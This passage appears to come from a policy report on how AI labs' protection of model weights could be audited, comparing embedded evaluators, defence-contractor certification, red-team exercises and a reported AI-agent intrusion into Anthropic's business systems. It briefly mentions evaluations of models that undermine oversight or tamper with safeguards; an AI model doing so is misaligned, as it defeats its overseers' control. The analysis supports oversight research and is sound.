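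The health auditors worked largely from documents, so even a paper audit can uncover widespread neglect. The organisations they examined had not hired them, which probably matters, although the comparison with the shops is loose because a missing risk analysis is much easier to spot than a flaw in a website's code. SOC 2 reports fall between the two cases, because accountants examine the evidence by hand, as the health auditors did, but the company under examination chooses and pays them, as the shops did.

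In the card experiment, a shop could fail, make the smallest possible repair and try again until it passed, and the certificate recorded only the pass. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect labs to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor publishes. This is good for security, but the final opinion then shows much less of the difference between a careful lab and a careless one. A regulator would learn more about a lab's usual effort from the auditor's first findings than from the final ones. Regulators could also copy the experiment by asking a lab to plant known weaknesses in a test system and counting how many the auditor finds.

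### Who now has to be audited

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. The audits probably cover weight security, though this is an inference from similar laws. Brundage and colleagues judged that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both fully cover information security. If an Illinois auditor checks a lab mainly against the lab's own published framework, the auditor can report only whether the lab kept its promises, some of which are weak. A year is also a long time between audits in this industry. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes in a lab's systems can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their underlying assumptions no longer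 hold.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also provides for outside security reviews. It asks each developer to name the attackers that its protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Auditors working under the code therefore have some definition of "secure" to test against.

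Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. They later agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The order is odd, since each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. It is also unclear from the list of deadlines whether "safety controls" include protection against theft.

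Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, raised the more basic objection that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a lab, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. A lab might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree with its assessor on a scope that leaves out the major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on auditors' work. As the article discloses, she runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind. Stricter accreditation rules would presumably bring it business, but she still seems right about the gap in the accord.

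The labs reply, roughly, that nobody has written the standards yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. OpenAI made a similar point when critics complained about its own programme. The lack of standards explains why the accord is vague, but it doesn't reduce the risk that auditors will be lenient. Borrowing rules from accounting is also difficult. Desai herself observes that specialists in AI models and specialists in auditing each lack some of the other's skills, so a definition that suited accounting firms might exclude the people who understand the models best.

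### Evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring outside evaluators into their companies, hoping to narrow the gap between what a lab knows about itself and what outsiders can find out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the team at six people and noted that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The new access could add much to METR's earlier work, such as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and took none of the other steps of an audit.

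Nearly all of this work concerns how models behave, as the published assignments show:

| Evaluator | Lab | Published assignment or first subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the lab's research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Attacking models to find weaknesses; alignment; safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
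| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest training run of its kind; the monitoring of models |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the lab's own alignment tests work |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |

None of these examiners was assigned to find out whether somebody could steal the weights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about models that subvert their developers' control. This work overlaps somewhat with security, because a monitor that catches a model tampering with its safeguards might also catch one copying files it should not. But a foreign agency breaking into the network or bribing an engineer is a different problem that calls for different examiners.

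METR's role at Anthropic is the most likely exception. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic's published commitments include protecting its weights, so METR could plausibly ask about that protection. So far METR has used its access for other work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of research. If METR did examine how well the weights are protected from theft, it would probably want help from security specialists, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits at AAL-2.

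OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These limits may be tolerable for a study of a model's behaviour, but they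 would badly weaken a security audit, which depends on finding the engineers who know about workarounds to security controls.

The examiners' independence is a problem at both labs, in different ways. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that bind accountants. He also thought METR was too small for the job, and pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it.

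Examiners can also have financial ties to the labs they examine. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, so Accenture has a large stake in keeping the relationship going. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides its devices and workspace.

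Gyges is right that none of these evaluators has a regulator's authority, but he may underrate what they can do without it. Transluce intends to publish which access it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If a lab refused a reasonable request to inspect its weight storage, this kind of disclosure would make the refusal public, and under the informativeness principle the refusal would be evidence about the lab's effort. So far no embedded evaluator is known to have made that request.

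## Facility clearances and cybersecurity assessments for defence contractors

Embedded evaluators have no authority beyond what a lab grants them. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, has more leverage over its contractors because it can refuse to buy from companies that don't protect its information. It uses facility clearances for classified information and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for sensitive but unclassified information, such as many technical drawings of military equipment. A regulator that wants to examine labs could copy parts of either system.

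### How a company gets and keeps a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a contract. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates the company.

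One part of the investigation concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. On a standard form, the company declares its foreign ties, including foreign shareholders with 5% or more of any class of its shares, foreign directors, and debts and income from abroad. If these ties could expose classified information, DCSA requires countermeasures that depend on how much control the foreigners have. If an investor has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. Under the strictest arrangements, a foreign owner hands its voting rights to government-approved US citizens who hold clearances.

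Some of the company's managers also need personal clearances, including the chair of the board, the executive with final responsibility for the facility, the security officer and the official in charge of preventing insider threats. The government therefore knows whom to hold responsible if security fails.

After that, the company must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a set of rules that became a federal regulation in 2021. Only employees who have a clearance and need classified information for their work may see it. The company must train its staff, inspect itself every year, and report suspicious contacts, changes of ownership and intrusions into classified systems. It needs DCSA's authorisation before it processes classified information on a computer system. Under the draft SL5 standard, by contrast, the company's own security chief would accredit a facility.

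DCSA reviews cleared facilities by reading records, interviewing employees and inspecting the premises. It then rates each one superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A facility that broadly follows the manual gets at least a satisfactory rating, and the two higher ratings are for companies that do more than the manual requires. A company rated unsatisfactory can lose its clearance and, as a result, its classified contracts.

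### The 2019 audit

Since 2016, Pentagon contracts have required 110 security controls for sensitive unclassified information. For years, contractors in effect attested to their own compliance by signing, and the offices that awarded the contracts had no process for checking their claims.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. It dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no controlled unclassified information, or the company kept that information only on government systems. All nine remaining companies had deficiencies. (The audit also revisited a tenth company from an earlier audit.) Some of the deficiencies were elementary failures to use strong passwords, fix known vulnerabilities or use multifactor authentication, measures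 that RAND's scale lists at SL1, the level for stopping amateurs.

The auditors did not choose the nine contractors at random. If they had, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 72% of comparable contractors had deficiencies. That figure is therefore only a rough guide, but the nine are unlikely to be the only contractors with deficiencies.

The Pentagon did not know which contractors held its sensitive information, or how much they held. Contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, but these were only the ones they had detected. The audit also found that classified information had spilled into a contractor's unclassified systems. Neither the contractor nor the agency it worked for acted promptly, and the information stayed unprotected on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. The case shows that the manual's reporting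 rules work only if people follow them, though one case can't show how often clearances fail.

### CMMC's levels and scores

The Pentagon created CMMC in 2020 to check whether contractors had the controls their contracts already required. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes three CMMC levels, which are unrelated to RAND's security levels.

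| CMMC level | Information covered | Controls | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Non-public information from ordinary federal contracts | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| Level 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which the government requires holders to safeguard | 110 | An accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company itself | Every three years |
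| Level 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessment centre | Every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. A company that knowingly signs a false affirmation risks a federal lawsuit.

Level 1 is pass or fail. At Level 2, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, depending on its importance. Scores can fall as low as −203 because the more important controls are worth more than one point. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate, but only if each missing control is worth one point, with a narrow exception. It must then close the gaps within 180 days, as SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap* explains. A company without multifactor authentication can't get even a conditional certificate.

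Before outside assessments began, contractors had to score themselves. Few public comparisons exist between a company's self-reported and assessed scores, but the gap can be large. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, a consultant later gave it −142, and the discrepancy ended in a legal settlement. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported on two August 2026 surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance help to contractors, so they benefit from doubts about self-assessment.

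A duty to report scores also leaves gaps if it applies only to new contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) found security problems at academic and research contractors too. It warned that such problems could go undetected because an interim rule of November 2020 did not apply to existing contracts.

CMMC has rules on several points that the White House accord leaves open about who may audit a lab. A private accreditation body, The Cyber AB, authorises the assessment firms, and each firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by the Pentagon's centre. A lead assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Nobody may assess a company they helped prepare for CMMC within the previous three years. But the contractor still chooses and pays its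 assessor, as the shops in the card experiment did.

### The suspension of outside assessments

The Pentagon planned to phase in CMMC over three years. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026), outside assessments at Level 2 were to begin on 10 November 2026 and government assessments at Level 3 a year later, with full implementation in November 2028.

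The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it had started, and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Officials had to remove requirements for outside and government certificates from their calls for bids, the law blog Byte Back (2026) reported. They may now ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, although the Pentagon still carries out some assessments itself. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of December 2026, most contractors are again assessing their own security, though they now have to give a score and affirm it every year.

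In its announcement, the War Department (2026) blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. The shortage was real. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the Pentagon's estimate that 35% of them would need an outside assessment. That is about 70,000 companies, or 23,000 a year on a three-year cycle. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms, so each would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year, roughly one every working day. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

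The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. The Small Business Administration put the cost of outside certification for a small firm at up to about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The Small Business Administration's figure probably includes the cost of adding missing controls that contractors had already promised to have.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors sent the Pentagon more than 1,100 responses and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since the pause saves them money. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that CMMC needed to rely less on assessments of a company's security at a single moment. She has a point, but the suspension left most companies with no outside check instead of an infrequent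 one. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who had held the same office, opposed loosening the standard.

### Would either regime protect a lab's weights?

As written, neither regime would protect weights that a lab developed for itself. Controlled unclassified information has to come from the government or be created or held on its behalf, and the definition that GAO quotes explicitly excludes other information that a company keeps in its own systems. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has commissioned. A lab could therefore earn a Level 2 certificate for a small, separate network that handles military documents without the assessors ever looking at the servers that hold its best model.

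Congress or an agency could rewrite the definitions to include weights, but only the 24 extra controls at CMMC Level 3 are meant to counter advanced persistent threats, the government's term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for states. RAND's SL4 requires a hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, but Level 2 does not. A lab with a perfect Level 2 score of 110 could still be an easy target for an intelligence agency. Level 2's 110 controls are also designed to keep information confidential, so they focus more on preventing an attacker from copying a model than on preventing one from planting a backdoor in it.

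Other parts of the two regimes would transfer better:

- The check on foreign ownership would suit labs, several of which have raised money from sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf. None of the audits that the labs have announced is known to cover it.
- A named executive with personal responsibility would make it harder for a lab to treat a lapse as nobody's fault. Requiring that executive, or the researchers, to hold a clearance would be much more disruptive, since clearances are generally limited to US citizens.
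- CMMC requirements follow the information to subcontractors that store, process or transmit it. A similar rule for weights would reach the cloud companies that host them.
- The Pentagon's own centre assesses companies at Level 3, so the company has no choice of assessor. There are few frontier labs, so a government team could examine all of them without the shortage that held up CMMC.

The complaint about costs for small firms is weaker for AI labs. Small businesses make up about three quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, and a cost of $593,800 could easily deter one from bidding for a contract. That sum would be trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but it could still matter to a start-up or a lab's smaller suppliers. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what a company holds and how much harm could result if it were stolen.

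### Making security a condition of federal business

Mitch and colleagues at RAND proposed adapting the contractor approach to AI by extending FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A developer that wanted federal customers would work out its tier (high, medium or low), submit a security plan and undergo an assessment by an outside firm. Once authorised, it would have to report incidents, accept regular vulnerability scans and renew its authorisation. If it fell short, the government could demand a plan to fix the problems, or suspend or revoke the authorisation.

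Their alternative is a statutory mandate, under which Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce to enforce security standards on every developer of high-risk models. They also considered certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with some help from the government. They rated the four options as follows:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
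|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based on the seven American regimes, interviews and published research. The reasoning behind the middle rating for federal authorisation seems sound. The scheme would cover only developers that choose to sell to the government, and some would stop selling if its requirements were too strict. Its tiers would also depend on how sensitive the data is and the impact of the use, so a lab's most capable unreleased model, which no agency uses, might get little attention.

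The worked example suggests how much federal business would have to be worth to deter carelessness. With an audit every year, a penalty of $167 million for failing was enough. With one every three years, as in CMMC, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million, even assuming that a lab could not be careful only in the year of the audit. The contracts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, and only part of that would have been profit. Labs' federal business has probably grown since, and losing an authorisation might also put off private customers. Still, a lab could reasonably decide that giving up federal contracts would cost less than defending itself against a state attacker.

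The main argument for a statute is that a stolen model can do the same harm whether or not the lab had government customers, and a lab that sells nothing to the government may have the weakest security. Of the four approaches, only the mandate explicitly lists protection against state attackers as a goal. It would also require in-person inspections and quarterly risk reports, whereas the federal-use scheme relies on periodic audits by outside firms.

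The argument against strict rules for all high-risk developers is that they could be expensive, slow research and keep new companies out. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend largely on how dangerous one expects AI to become, and that strict government standards may be justified if it could cause catastrophic harm. The federal-use scheme has the practical advantage that the White House could start it through the budget office and procurement rules, without waiting for Congress. It could also give assessors some experience with labs before a mandate arrived.

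Both plans could be delayed or suspended, as CMMC was. Almost six years passed between its creation and the first contracts that required it, and then a memo halted outside assessments four months before they were due to become mandatory. This happened even though a 2019 law required the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors. The Pentagon had set the assessment rules and timetable by regulation. A statute for labs would be harder to suspend if the statute itself specified the outside assessments and their starting date.

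## Penetration tests and government red-team exercises

A CMMC assessor can confirm that a contractor uses multifactor authentication. A penetration test or red-team exercise can show whether it stops someone trying to break in, but outsiders rarely see the results.

### How an authorised attack works

Breaking into a computer system is generally a crime unless the owner permits it, so a test starts with a written agreement, the rules of engagement. It lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may not use, the dates, and whom to call if something breaks. If a cloud company runs any of the systems, the testers may need its permission too. A few senior people at the lab, often called the control group, know about the test and can halt it. When defenders report something suspicious, the control group can check whether it comes from the testers or a real intruder.

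The parties also agree on an objective. In a penetration test, this is usually to find as many flaws as possible in a particular system within days or weeks, while in a red-team exercise it is to obtain something a real thief would want. At a lab, the control group could place a harmless marker file where the lab stores its weights and ask the red team to retrieve it, so nobody has to touch the weights. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop a short text file, so retrieving one shows only that the team could reach the weights. A dummy file as large as the weights would also test whether the team could get them out.

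The testers then study the lab, try to get in and work towards the objective, logging everything they do. Afterwards, the defenders compare this log with their own records to see which steps they noticed and how quickly. The testers report the weaknesses they used, the lab fixes them, and the same team or another one tries again.

### What CISA's red team found

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, tested a large federal agency for about eight months in 2023 and described the exercise in its advisory AA24-193A. For the first five months, its red team imitated a state attacker without warning the agency's defenders. The team aimed to take over the agency's network and find routes from there into other organisations. It then spent three months helping the defenders.

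The red team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and separately by phishing an employee. It found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file, including two that nobody had changed in over eight years. It then took over the agency's whole Windows network, including its most sensitive servers, and moved on to a partner organisation. CISA says ordinary audits and assessments rarely test such routes between organisations, partly because of legal agreements and divided ownership of the networks.

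The defenders missed the attack even when it was conspicuous. A bug in one of the team's tools caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and no alarm went off. After reaching its main goals, the team imitated less skilled attackers to draw attention. After five months, the agency's security operations centre, which watches for intruders, still did not appear to be investigating, so CISA told the centre about the test.

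The agency already had some evidence of the intrusion. Its security software had caught several of the team's tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on the network without the operations centre knowing. A checklist audit would have found the security software installed and working.

A strong reputation for security did not guarantee detection either. In 2022 the red team tested a large critical infrastructure organisation that, according to CISA (2023), had a mature cyber posture. The team moved between several of its sites and reached systems next to its most sensitive ones. Multifactor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time. CISA reported that the organisation detected nothing during the test, even when the team tried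 to provoke a response.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), advisory AA24-326A, describes a test requested by another critical infrastructure organisation. The testers took over a domain controller (a server that manages accounts across a network) and a dashboard for operating industrial equipment. They got in through a remote-access tool left over from another company's security assessment (WaterISAC, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, 2024). A test can therefore make its target less secure, and somebody has to check that the testers have removed their tools.

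These three cases do not show how often red teams succeed, because CISA chooses which exercises to publish and presumably prefers those with lessons for others.

### Tests that financial regulators require

The United Kingdom has run a regular programme of such tests, called CBEST, since 2014. The regulators can require a bank, insurer or other important financial firm to take part. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* divides the work among four parties:

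| Party | Who chooses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Set by law | Identifies the business services to test, agrees the scope, oversees the test and the repairs |
| Control group | The firm; the regulator must approve changes | Manages the test, keeps it secret from other staff, halts it if necessary |
| Threat intelligence provider | The firm, from an accredited list | Works out who might plausibly attack the firm and what they could learn about it, and writes attack scenarios |
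| Penetration tester | The firm, from an accredited list | Carries out the scenarios and assesses how well the firm detects and responds to them |

The scenarios come from research into real attackers, so the testers are less free to choose the attacks they are good at. The regulator also helps set the scope, which makes it harder for a firm to leave out its weakest important system.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about six weeks for setting up the test, ten for gathering intelligence, fourteen for the attack and four for closing. The whole project takes nine to twelve months on average. Testers attack the firm's live business systems unless a legal or ethical obstacle prevents it. They must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its defenders, altered the reports or pressed them for a good result. This rule is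 sensible but probably hard to rely on, because testers would have to report the client who pays them.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests in which testers successfully used 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic can be a small step in an attack, so this is not a count of break-ins. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets, poorly tuned monitoring and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Important banks and insurers still have these problems after a decade of such tests, so young AI companies probably have some of them too.

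The European Union has a similar system. The European Central Bank published the TIBER-EU framework for these tests in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo them, normally at least every three years. The attack must last at least twelve weeks. The roles are much the same as in CBEST, except that some firms may use their own staff as testers. Those firms still need an outside intelligence provider and must use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks must always use outside testers.

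### Announced and unannounced tests

An announced test is cheaper and safer, and it can find more flaws in a given time because the staff can help the testers. However, it reveals little about how well the firm detects attacks, because defenders who expect one watch more closely than usual. CBEST is a compromise in which the firm's senior managers know about the test well in advance but the defenders are not supposed to. The managers have 40 working days after the regulator's letter just to get in touch and start the process, and they could use that time to fix weaknesses.

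Defenders can also get used to a particular team. The federal agency's defenders were accustomed to catching internal red teams that always used certain methods, and CISA's new methods evaded nearly all of its detection. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and UK regulators question firms that keep the same ones.

A regulator would probably need a new law to run unannounced tests on AI labs. CISA is allowed to test federal agencies without their permission, but it tested both infrastructure organisations at their request.

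### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into the lab's business systems. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. Anthropic had not commissioned the attack, but it has a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report flaws and follow certain rules. The Washington Post broke the story, and *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes it in detail.

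The agents exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic said the agents also reached some business contact details and basic user account records, but not customers' conversations with its models or the code or weights of its AI systems. It closed these routes and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

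The two companies disagree about several points:

- **Speed.** Cathedral said that its agents needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both could be true if Cathedral started the clock when it turned to the other companies' software.
- **Rules.** Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice for security research and kept its access to data to a minimum.
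- **Risk.** Cathedral saw a serious mismatch between what attackers can now do and the defences around some of America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic said that Cathedral was exaggerating the implications for national security.

Both have an obvious interest in their version. Cathedral has raised $160 million from investors, and three federal agencies have recently hired it. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but that many companies struggle with the same risk.

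Anthropic's detection is hard to judge from what the company has disclosed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. That is better than the federal agency managed in five months, but an outsider would need a timeline of the intrusion to know how much the monitoring missed.

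The break-in neither contradicts nor strongly supports Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights. Cathedral says it limited its access, so its agents might have been able to go further. The business records could also help a spy work out which employees have access to the weights and who might accept a bribe. A red-team exercise at a lab should therefore include ordinary office software, even if the objective is a marker file on a guarded server.

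### Tests that labs commission themselves

RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommended that labs hire outside red teams that can simulate the relevant attackers. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was carrying out simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but the announcement gave no results. Other labs may well run similar tests, since penetration tests are routine at large technology companies.

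No lab is known to have published the objective, rules and outcome of an attempt to reach its model weights. "We regularly carry out penetration tests" could describe a two-week scan of a website or a year of attacks on the servers that hold the weights. Without showing a thief how to get in, a lab could make this claim far more informative by saying who conducted the attack, how long it lasted, what was off limits, whether the defenders knew about it and whether the team reached its objective.

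### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a lab does publish its results, and that red teams have failed to reach the marker file three times in a row. Treat the three attacks as independent, each with the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all three fail is (1 − *p*)³. If *p* were 63%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so higher values are implausible, but anything lower is still compatible with the results at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after *n* failed attacks the upper bound is

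p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attacks in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A lab tested at DORA's minimum pace of once every three years would need more than 80 years to collect 29 clean results. By then it would have replaced all its systems many times, so the early results would be worthless.

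Even these bounds are too optimistic if the attacks are not independent. If the same team tries the same methods three times, three failures may provide little more evidence than one, and the bound after one failure is 95%. A team can also fail because it runs out of time, as CISA's did in 2022. A report should distinguish such failures from attacks that the defences stopped.

The bound also applies only to attackers no stronger than the testers. Six people attacking for fourteen weeks put in 84 person-weeks. RAND designed SL4 for a standard state operation, which involves 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, about 62 times as much. The specialists can also bribe or threaten employees, which no rules of engagement would allow. So a lab could pass every commercial red-team exercise and still be unable to keep out a state attacker, and few testers outside governments could imitate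 one well.

A successful test suggests that more capable attackers could also get in. If a small startup can reach Anthropic's salary records, a capable intelligence service almost certainly can too. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that China might not be far behind Cathedral. That seems fair for the business systems, but nobody has shown that the same route leads to the model weights.

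Clean results also become outdated quickly because attackers are getting better tools. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report, describes a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, in which its Mythos model found flaws in highly sensitive government systems. This was a demonstration, not a breach (The Next Web, 2026), but the UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. A clean test that predates such models is weak evidence that a lab could withstand attackers who now have them.

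### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness existed, but a careful lab can have weaknesses too. In the worked example, a regulator initially thinks a lab is 50% likely to be careless. Suppose a professional red team would reach the marker file at 90% of careless labs and 40% of careful ones. If the team succeeds, the regulator should raise its estimate to 69%, and if the team fails, lower it to 14%. A penalty for letting the team reach the file would have to exceed $200 million to deter carelessness, and careful labs would have to pay it after 40% of tests.

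Now suppose that a government team as strong as a top intelligence service would succeed against 99% of careless labs and 90% of careful ones. Its success should raise the estimated probability that a lab was careless only from 50% to 52%, and the penalty would have to be about $1.1 billion. This team is a better test of whether a state could steal the weights, but its success is almost no evidence of how hard the lab tried.

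As with a real breach, how a red team got in is better evidence of a lab's security effort than the fact that it got in. An administrator password left unchanged for eight years suggests neglect, while a previously unknown flaw that took the team months to find does not. Regulators should be wary of fining a lab merely because a red team got in, and should look at which weaknesses the team used and how the lab responded.

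The federal agency responded poorly at first. CISA's team told its contacts there about the unpatched server soon after getting in, but the agency took over two weeks to install the available fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. Its incident report described the original break-in but not how far the team had spread. The agency later removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts that programs use) as unnecessary and rebuilt whole clusters of servers.

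Like the shops in the card experiment, a lab may be able to pass a retest by fixing only the flaws in the report. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave underlying problems in place, such as poor records of which systems a firm has. A retest that follows the original attack route shows only that this route is closed.

If a second team tests the system before the lab has fixed anything, comparing the two teams' findings can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another, working independently, finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The second team found a third of the first team's 12. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain. The real number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are easy for both teams to find and others are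 hard for either. The lab could fix all 18 and truthfully report that it had fixed every known weakness, while leaving a dozen or more for a patient attacker to look for.

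## Mock attacks on nuclear plants as a precedent

American nuclear power plants have faced compulsory mock attacks since 1991, more than two decades longer than British banks have. The attackers are armed teams instead of hackers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, calls these tests force-on-force inspections.

### How an inspection works

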